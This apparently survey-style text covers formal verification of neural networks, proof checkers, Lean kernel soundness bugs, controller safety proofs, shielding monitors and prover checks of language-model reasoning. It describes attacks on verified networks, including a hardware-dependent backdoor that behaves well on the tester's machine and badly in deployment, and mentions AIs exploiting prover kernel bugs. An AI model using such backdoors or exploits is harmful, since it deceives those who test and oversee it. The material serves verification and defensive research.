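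Bugs turn up in well-established tools. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in an SMT solver could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. Jia and Rinard (2020) report in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that Reluplex and another verifier, MIPVerify, have both occasionally given wrong answers on large benchmarks. A certificate that a separate program can check protects against such bugs, but not against rounding errors in the deployed network.

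### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it has the even numbers but not the odd ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³
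- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Precision can also change the result. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision, which networks usually use, but 1 in double precision.

A unit in a network may add hundreds of products, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the software library and the processor. It sometimes also depends on chance, because a graphics processor divides the work among many cores that may finish in a different order each time. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

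A bound that is correct for real numbers can miss the value a program computes, because rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. Suppose a verifier calculates limits for the sum of 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. If it starts with 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, both limits are exactly 1, but a program that starts with 2⁵³ + 1 returns 0. If the verifier also started with 2⁵³ + 1, it would put this first result between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. The final limits would then be 0 and 2, which include the program's answer. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds always contain the exact value, but are certain to contain the program's value only if the verifier has information about which orders give the most extreme results.

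### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard investigated what someone could achieve by choosing only the input. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, which passes the encoded question to the optimisation program Gurobi. They then attacked five implementations of the networks' convolutional layers, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. The attack has three steps:

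1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that its label is robust. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original makes the proof fail.
2. Among all the permitted alterations of this image, find one where the correct label wins by the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of about two ten-millionths to small patches of the altered image, keeping those that reduce the margin, until the label flips or 1,000 rounds have passed.

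The attack produced images that the running network mislabelled, although MIPVerify had reported that no permitted alteration could change the label. The attack's last step works because accumulated rounding errors make the output vary irregularly when the input changes by less than a millionth. These errors follow a different pattern in each implementation, so the search must be repeated for each one.

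These images are contrived, since the first step looks for a proof that barely succeeds. The attack would fail against a proof with a comfortable margin. But someone who supplies the network can do far more damage. Jia and Rinard also constructed weights that made CROWN, a bound-propagation method related to α,β-CROWN, give wrong results.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical flaws in the optimisation program inside a complete verifier. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers based on sound bound propagation don't have these flaws. Their own attack defeats those verifiers too, because it targets the difference between the exact network and the deployed one.

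Szász and colleagues build networks with a backdoor that responds to the machine rather than the input. For example, a hidden unit could compute 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In floating-point arithmetic, it returns 1 or 0 depending on the order of operations, and later layers can use the result to switch the labels. In exact arithmetic the unit always returns 1, so a proof about the exact network does not cover the switched labels. They tested the attack on several leading verifiers that are sound for real numbers, and it worked against all of them. Calculating the bounds exactly would not have helped, because the deployed network rounds its calculations.

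Such a backdoor is a concern mainly for a lender that buys its network from a supplier rather than training its own. The supplier could make the network behave well on the machine where the lender tests it and badly on the one where the lender uses it. Even without tampering, reordering the operations can change an answer. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues that caused inputs to be misclassified this way.

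### Making the proof match the program

A verifier can prevent its own rounding errors from producing a false proof by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which is called sound rounding. Jia and Rinard note that some tools already do this. Sound rounding also accounts for rounding errors in the deployed program if that program adds numbers in a known, fixed order.

When the order of additions is unknown, the verifier could prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. A standard bound on the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is about (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 784 numbers between −1 and 1, this gives about 0.037, usually far more than the actual error. These bounds also accumulate from layer to layer, so the required margin may become too large for any proof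 to succeed. Some programs change more than the order of additions. Winograd convolution, one of the five implementations that Jia and Rinard attacked, saves time by replacing the usual multiplications with a different calculation, and has larger errors.

Quantised networks avoid the problem by using whole numbers, because integer addition gives the same result in every order if the numbers stay within range. Jia and Rinard recommend quantisation, and Szász and colleagues mention the closely related fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that hold in practice. But quantising a network changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the quantised version, and the lender has to run that version even if it is less accurate.

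A third remedy is to model the software and hardware that will run the network. ONNX files do not contain enough detail for this, so *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* recommends verifying the network's C code, where the order of operations is explicit. The compiler and processor then have to preserve that order. For existing systems, *TAO* (2025) mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a given combination of hardware and software adds numbers. Operators can also use libraries that always give the same result, but these slow the network down.

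### Multipliers as a certificate

To guard against bugs in the verifier, we need evidence that someone else can check. Running the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but an "unsat" result needs a proof. For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma gives a very short proof.

Take the two-ReLU network from the section on Z3 and the claim that its output y never reaches 1.2. When both ReLUs are on, y = 2x₁ − 1. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy three conditions:

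- y − 2x₁ + 1 = 0 (the network's equation)
- 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 (the upper limit on the input)
- y − 1.2 ≥ 0 (the negated property)

Multiply the left-hand sides by −1, 2 and 1 and add them up:

−(y − 2x₁ + 1) + 2(1 − x₁) + (y − 1.2) = −0.2.

If a counterexample existed, the first term would be 0 and the other two at least 0, so the total could not be negative. But the variables cancel and the total is −0.2, so this case has no counterexample. The multipliers −1, 2 and 1 are the certificate. An equation can have a multiplier of either sign, but an inequality's multiplier cannot be negative, because that would reverse the inequality.

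Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and inequalities of this kind has no solution. The simplex method may take many steps to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

### Marabou's proof tree

A ReLU is not linear, so one set of multipliers is not enough for a whole network. Marabou records a tree of the cases it splits the query into, with a set of multipliers at each leaf. For our network, it could first split on whether the first ReLU is on, then split the "on" case again. In the table, r₂ is the output of the second ReLU, which bound propagation limits to 1.

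| Case | Combination of constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | −(y − r₂) + (1 − r₂) + (y − 1.2) | −0.2 |
| Both on | −(y − 2x₁ + 1) + 2(1 − x₁) + (y − 1.2) | −0.2 |
| First on, second off | −(y − x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₁) + x₂ + (y − 1.2) | −0.2 |

Marabou stores only the multipliers for the equations, since a checker can work out the multipliers for the variables' bounds from those bounds. With both ReLUs on, it would store just −1. The checker then calculates that −y + 2x₁ − 1, which should equal 0, is at most −1.2 + 2 − 1 = −0.2. Marabou finds its multipliers with rounded arithmetic, but slight errors in them don't invalidate the proof as long as the upper bound the checker calculates is still negative.

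The checker also has to confirm that every split is on a ReLU in the network and covers both of its states. Otherwise, a faulty verifier could leave out a case that contains a counterexample.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou comes with a checker written in C++, but the checker also uses rounded numbers and may contain bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a replacement written in the interactive theorem prover Imandra. Imandra uses exact arithmetic and lets users write a program and prove theorems about it in the same language.

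They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof works upwards from the ends of the branches. At the end of a branch, valid multipliers rule out a solution, as in the example above. At a split, the ReLU is either on or off, so any solution of the query before the split would also solve one of the two cases after it. If neither case has a solution, neither does the query before the split. This argument uses only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The harder half, that multipliers always exist, affects whether Marabou can produce a certificate but not whether the checker is sound.

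The researchers tested the checker on two small networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles on curved paths and one that steers a robot. The times are averages per query.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's time to find a proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

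Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou's search, although checking a certificate is supposed to be much easier than finding it. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of this. Desmartin and colleagues also blame the checker's use of simple lists to store numbers that are mostly zeros, and they expect better data structures to help a lot. Their earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs and did not yet have a complete correctness proof.

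The test was also fairly easy. The researchers left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more and switched off some of the shortcuts Marabou normally uses to tighten bounds. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so certificates for harder queries may be very large. When Desmartin and colleagues published the earlier version, they knew of no other neural network verifier that produced proofs.

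### Proving a verifier's own code

A proof about a verifier's code would cover all of its answers, whereas a certificate covers only one. Mature verifiers are too large for such a proof, so *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses one essential part of a verifier called VeRAPAk. VeRAPAk divides the permitted inputs into boxes, passes each box to an external verifier, and divides the box again if the answer is "unknown". If the dividing routine lost a box, VeRAPAk could report a property as proved without having covered every input.

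The researchers modelled the routine in Dafny, a programming language that uses Z3 to prove that programs meet stated conditions. They proved that cutting each of a box's M dimensions into d parts gives dᴹ smaller boxes. These lie inside the original box, overlap at most along their edges, and have volumes that add up to that of the original. For example, cutting a 10-by-8 rectangle into four parts in each direction gives 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. The model has about 400 lines, of which roughly 100 describe the routine and the rest guide Z3. Z3 checks everything in just over two minutes.

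The proof assumes that the external verifier is correct and that a sorting function from NumPy, a Python library, works as intended. It also treats all numbers as exact, because Z3 is very slow at floating-point arithmetic. VeRAPAk itself runs in Python and rounds numbers. For example, if the published algorithm cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts in double precision, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between the two, so the program loses no input here, but the theorem's guarantee that the parts cover the interval exactly does not hold for the program.

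Davis and colleagues therefore also tested the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violation of the proved conditions. The tests tolerate relative errors of up to one part in 10,000 to avoid false alarms from rounding, so they could miss gaps billions of times wider than the one at 0.6.

The researchers also proved that the program eventually stops dividing boxes. With exact numbers it could go on forever, so the Dafny model gives each box a limited budget of further cuts. They derive the budget from the smallest positive number in single precision, 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which an interval of length 1 reaches after 149 halvings. For an image with 784 pixels, this allows 784 × 149 = 116,816 cuts in succession, each of which may double the number of boxes, so the program could run for longer than the age of the universe without contradicting the theorem. The program also has to enforce the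 budget itself, because halving the interval between two neighbouring floating-point numbers can return the same interval, and a program that kept putting it back in the queue would never finish.

### What the checker rests on

The theorem about the Imandra checker starts from Marabou's query, which consists of equations, limits and a list of ReLUs. It does not cover the translation of the network file and the specification into that query, so an error there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong network. The theorem also relies on Imandra being correct. Even the kernel, the small trusted core of an interactive theorem prover, can contain bugs, as users of Lean discovered in the summer of 2026.

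On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture states that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on July 28 to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. De Moura, Lean's creator, and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. A corrected version came out the same day, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

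The bug concerned types whose definitions refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel replaces such a definition with a simpler auxiliary one. This step dropped any parameter that the data did not use, so the kernel never checked it and could miss an invalid expression there. The part of Lean that reads ordinary code would have rejected the expression, but Lean also lets users write programs that construct definitions and send them straight to the kernel.

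Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used a bug in Lean's kernel to prove that 0 = 1 with the strictest checks switched on. Listing the axioms behind a theorem is a standard precaution, but Lean's command for doing so reported none and did not expose the problem. Brossard warns that anyone who had used Lean proofs as evidence to certify aircraft software or security products would need to recheck those proofs with a corrected kernel.

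### What a second kernel adds

Nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean written in a different programming language, also accepted Kumar's proof. It did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar used an older version with an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The false proof therefore needed a different bug in each kernel to pass both. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's because its developer had copied that part of the design. The developer is proving lean4lean correct, and de Moura expects that this work would have exposed the bug once it reached these types.

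Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble and knows of no case in which one detected an error that a prover's kernel had missed. Paulson, who works on Isabelle, would rather make kernels smaller. Isabelle, for example, constructs recursive types and functions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot lead to a false theorem.

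Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied some evidence for the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda would have rejected proofs that relied on any of the errors the system found. A smaller kernel would probably have had fewer errors, so Paulson's advice makes sense for new provers, but people who already use Lean can run a second kernel today.

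They have good reason to, because AI systems now both write proofs and find ways around the checks. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Less than a week before the Collatz bug became known, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol's help. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a short, bogus proof of the theorem. The company's researchers found the bug responsible while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in a function for handling text rather than in the kernel.

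Rechecking a proof is not always practical, however. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's writer to examine the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Checking a proof with more kernels also cannot correct a misleading theorem. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean statement replaces the required equality with a subtraction that never goes below zero, so 3 and 3 count as two primes that add up to 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the statement as written.

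## From a proof about the network to a proof about the system

A checked certificate can establish that a network has a stated property. A proof that a car controlled by the network stays on the road must also account for how the car moves, how accurate its sensor is, and what the network does at every later step.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, adapt an example that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road, and a network uses the current and previous readings to adjust the car's sideways velocity. At each time step:

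- The wind speed changes by at most 1.
- The car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed.
- The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
- The car's software adds the network's output to the velocity.

The car is on the road while its position is between −3 and 3.

A limit on the network's output does not keep it there. A network that always returns 0 satisfies any such limit, but if the wind rises to 1 and stays there, the car is at position 4 after four steps. It isn't enough to steer towards the middle either. Suppose the sensor is perfect and the network's output is always minus the current reading:

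| Step | Wind speed | Position | Network's output | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| 5 | 1 | −4 | | |

This network steers towards the middle every time, yet the car leaves the road at step 5 because it has built up too much velocity by the time the wind drops.

### A property that covers every time step

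Daggitt and colleagues require the following of the network. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25.

The update rules explain these numbers. If the network and the wind changed nothing, the car would repeat its last move and arrive at 2 × current position − previous position. The network's output and the change in the wind shift it from there, so

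next position = 2 × current position − previous position + output + change in wind.

The network receives readings instead of positions, which adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The wind adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the middle.

The rest of the proof is by induction. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, so the property applies and the car is on the road at the next step too. A car that starts in the middle, with no sideways velocity and no wind, is at most 1 from the middle after the first step. It therefore stays on the road for a journey of any length. The network in the table violates the property at step 4, where the readings are −1 and 2, the output is 1 and the sum is −3.

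This argument holds for any controller with the property, whatever its weights, so an interactive theorem prover can check it without any details of the network. A network verifier can then check that the network has the property, which doesn't require a model of wind or roads.

### Metres on one side, rescaled numbers on the other

The two halves do not fit together immediately, because networks usually train best on rescaled inputs. The car's software converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The verifier Marabou therefore has to look for inputs z₁ and z₂ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which

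16z₁ − 8z₂ + output ≤ 2.75 or 16z₁ − 8z₂ + output ≥ 5.25.

This is the negation of the same property, but an automotive engineer would struggle to recognise it. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two descriptions. People usually write the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the interactive prover, and rely on their own judgement that the three versions agree. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that researchers have found mismatches between the property used in training and the one verified, even for simple robustness.

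In the Vehicle language, the user writes the property once, in metres, together with the conversion. The proof then has four steps:

1. The user proves in the interactive prover Agda that any controller with the property keeps the car on the road.
2. Vehicle turns the property into a training objective and into two queries for Marabou.
3. After training, Marabou checks both queries. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.
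4. If both queries are unsatisfiable, Vehicle exports the property to Agda as a lemma about the network, and the theorem from step 1 applies.

Step 3 is necessary because training towards a property doesn't guarantee it. Agda never reads the weights, so Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and Agda rejects the proof until Marabou has verified the new version.

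Agda accepts the lemma without checking Marabou's result, so the final theorem depends on the correctness of Marabou and Vehicle's compiler. Daggitt and colleagues have proved the translations for training and verification correct, but not the export to Agda. They hope to replace the fingerprint with certificates that the interactive prover can check. They also describe the car as a toy scenario, since a real car would have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

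### Four provers and a dosing device

Agda was the first interactive prover that Vehicle supported, but it is poorly equipped for physics. Its standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, for instance, so Vehicle has to export fractions instead. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends the export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proves the theorem about the car in all four provers. Each prover needs fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, while the parts for training and verification have more than 60,000.

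The choice of prover matters for their second example, a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin, because the drug concentration changes continuously between doses and Rocq has libraries for derivatives and limits. A network with 192 hidden units sets the next dose based on the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem states that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

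After a single dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. The network must satisfy

current concentration + peak from the new dose alone ≤ safe limit.

The proof assumes that each dose has reached its peak before the next is given. From then on, the contribution of the earlier doses only falls, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak, so the total stays within the limit. The peak comes at time ln(a/e)/(a − e), where a and e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This time is usually irrational, so the specification for Marabou uses upper and lower estimates, and Rocq proves that they are correct. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines.

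A network that never gave a dose would also satisfy the property, so the theorem does not show that the treatment works.

### Control envelopes in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is an interactive prover for systems that move continuously. In its differential dynamic logic, the statement [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, which can include choices, loops and differential equations. Users often prove such a statement for a control envelope, which defines all the actions a controller may take in each situation instead of prescribing one.

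*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) illustrates this with a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Suppose the gap is 25 metres, the rear car is closing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the controller acts once a second. Braking fully from a closing speed of v uses up v²/(2 × 5) metres of the gap.

| Action for one second | New gap | New closing speed | Gap needed to brake | Permitted? |
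|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 15 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | Yes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 14 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | No |

If an envelope permits only actions that leave the car able to brake in time, it prevents collisions forever. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the crosswind example.

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, transfers this guarantee to a network. ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula for which actions are allowed in which situations. A network verifier then searches for a safe situation in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If none exists, the car is safe for an unlimited time with the network in control.

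The formula contains squares, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curves with straight segments, pass the result to an ordinary verifier, and use an SMT solver to check any counterexamples against the exact formula. Without this check, they could not have proved one of their main results.

Those results concern a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, with a separate network of 270 ReLUs for each previous piece of advice. For intruders in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe if "clear of conflict" advice is ignored. The other six networks tested are unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For intruders that are climbing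 or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the first two networks.

In this work, no program checked that the KeYmaera X proof and the network result fit together. Vehicle automates that step, but it can't yet use Teuber and colleagues' verifier for nonlinear properties, because the verifier doesn't support the VNN-LIB 2.0 format.

### Reachability analysis

Both methods need someone to find a property that holds at every step. Reachability analysis avoids this by calculating which states the system can reach. A tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and computes a set that contains every output the network could give. It then computes a set that contains every state the physical system could reach before the network's next output, and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for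 the period covered.

The sets usually have to be slightly too large, and each step adds to the excess, so proofs tend to cover only a short time. In the crosswind example, the range of possible wind speeds also grows at every step, so the calculation would never converge.

A yearly comparison called ARCH-COMP has a category for systems with network controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results, including these:

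| System | Requirement | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead slows down | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | Reach a target height | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Robot with ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
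| Robot with robust training | Same | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Airplane | Limit sideways drift and tilt | 2 s | Three tools found violations |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Keep the aircraft apart | 10 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved three of eight cases and found violations in five |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance | 40 s | No tool settled it |

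The controllers have at most about a thousand units, far fewer than many networks that verifiers can handle on their own. In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but the sets it calculated grew too large to prove anything. CORA needed 412 seconds for one of the two robots and 2.3 seconds for the other, which suggests that robust training helps here as well.

Small changes to the model of the system can reverse a result. In most of these systems, the network acts at fixed intervals, but immrax models it as reacting continuously. The other three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement, while immrax found that it does not.

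Researchers have also tried to guarantee safety for unlimited time by training a second network to find a barrier, a boundary around the safe states that the system can never cross. *Vancomycert* (2026) lists barriers as an alternative to calculations that cover a limited time. According to Teuber and colleagues, however, by 2024 researchers had verified learned barriers for continuously moving systems only when the controllers were very simple.

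### ACAS Xu networks that lead to collisions

The ACAS Xu networks show how much a proof about a network can differ from a proof about the system that uses it. Most of these networks provably never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) investigated whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice stay apart. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

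The method first rounds positions, speeds and headings, so that each network has only finitely many inputs and the program can run it on all of them. It then works backwards from every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and at the same altitude. For each one, it calculates where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and checks whether the network would have given the advice that led to the collision. The search continues until no earlier situation is possible or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

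The program usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases without rounding, and the original networks also caused collisions. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

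Random testing would have missed many of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a collision, nearly all with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about seven in 150 million encounters ended in a collision.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. It covers only the version of the system that rounds the networks' inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft once a second. With the original networks, they found another collision at 964 feet per second.

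### Shielding

If a network cannot be proved safe, a separate program, the monitor, can check each action before the system carries it out, a technique called shielding. The monitor can use the same formula that ModelPlex derives from a control envelope. In the cruise control example, if the network selects acceleration when the gap is 25 metres, the monitor blocks that action and the car brakes instead.

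The proof then covers the envelope, the monitor and the fallback action, but not the network. The network can be any size, and its developers can retrain it without a new proof. But the monitor has to run for the whole journey and always needs a safe fallback, which is harder to find for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, than for a car, which can usually brake. A poor network would also trigger the fallback often, which could make a safe car unpleasant to ride in.

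An envelope based on worst-case assumptions can be needlessly strict. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) leaves some quantities in the proof open, and the system can tighten their limits as it gathers data. For example, a car could start with a cautious estimate of its braking power and keep a shorter distance once it has measured it. The proof covers all permitted values, so nobody has to redo it while the car is driving.

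A system can also easily achieve safety alone by never moving. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies a KeYmaera X proof and a monitor to part of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. Besides safety, it proves that there is a way to control the vehicle so that it reaches its target, whether it starts below, within or above the intended speed range.

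For collision avoidance, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a design that keeps part of the original advice table. A check module looks up each situation in the stored part first and runs the network only if there is no entry. This protects against some of the network's mistakes, but the system's safety also depends on the table. Jeannin and colleagues, whose envelope Teuber and colleagues used, found the original proposal for ACAS X unsafe before anyone replaced its table with a network.

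## Checking the conclusions and actions of language models

A monitor that checks each action works with a network of any size, so it suits language models, which are far too large for today's network verifiers. The prover receives a translation of one answer or one proposed action, along with relevant facts and rules, and determines whether the answer follows from them or the rules allow the action. It does not receive the model's weights, so the model itself remains unverified.

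### From sentences to a verdict

A language model translates the text into formulas. A prover then tries to derive both the conclusion and its negation from the premises. The verdict is "true" if the prover derives the conclusion, "false" if it derives the negation and "uncertain" if it derives neither. The system can send this verdict back to the model, with any error message or countermodel, so that the model can revise its answer.

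Suppose a lender's chatbot gives a customer this argument:

1. Only applicants with a guarantor receive a loan.
2. Dana has a guarantor.
3. Therefore, Dana will receive a loan.

The argument is invalid, because a guarantor may not be enough to get a loan. A correct translation of the first sentence is Loan(x) → Guarantor(x). From this and Guarantor(dana), Prover9 can derive neither Loan(dana) nor its negation. Mace4 finds a countermodel in which Dana has a guarantor but gets no loan, and the chatbot can use this countermodel to correct the answer.

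However, if the translator reads "only" as "all", the first formula becomes Guarantor(x) → Loan(x). Loan(dana) then follows, and the bad argument passes even though the proof is correct. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists eight kinds of mistranslation, including a reversed "if", a lost "not", and "there exists" in place of "for all".

### LINC and Logic-LM

Two systems from 2023 established this method. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) had a model translate each problem into formulas ten times, ran the theorem prover Prover9 on every translation, and took the most common result as the answer. The comparison was with chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language. On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written by experts, Prover9 raised the accuracy of the small model StarCoder+ from 41.8% to 56.0% and that of GPT-3.5 from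 54.9% to 62.6%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with Prover9 and 75.3% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the computer-generated problems of ProofWriter, GPT-4 with Prover9 reached 98.3%, well above its score with chain of thought. Having the models write formulas but draw the conclusions themselves did not help, so the benefit came from the prover.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, matched the solver to the type of problem. When a translation did not run, their system fell back on chain of thought. These are the results for GPT-4:

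| Problems | Solver | Accuracy with chain of thought | Accuracy with Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Pyke | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | Pyke | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | Prover9 | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | python-constraint | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | Z3 | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

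Z3 could run only a third of the translations for the law school questions, and 40% of the resulting answers were wrong. Most of these errors probably come from the translations, since Z3 itself is unlikely to be at fault. Sending error messages back to GPT-4 increased the share of FOLIO translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can show that a bracket is missing, but not that the model has confused "above" with "below", as GPT-4 did in one problem.

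Some translation errors make a good argument fail. One problem in LINC has the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas omit the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, so Prover9 cannot prove that Harry gained knowledge.

### Whether current models still gain from a prover

The models of 2023 were much weaker at reasoning than today's. Even for later models, the benefit of using a solver depends on the problem. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on puzzles about matching houses to their owners, colours and pets. It solved 28.2% with chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote constraints for a solver. On EntailmentBank, where arguments rely on unstated background knowledge, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it used a solver. A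 solver helps most when there are many possibilities to try and the problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on four sets of problems. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, the models did worse when they translated the problems for a solver than when they solved them directly.

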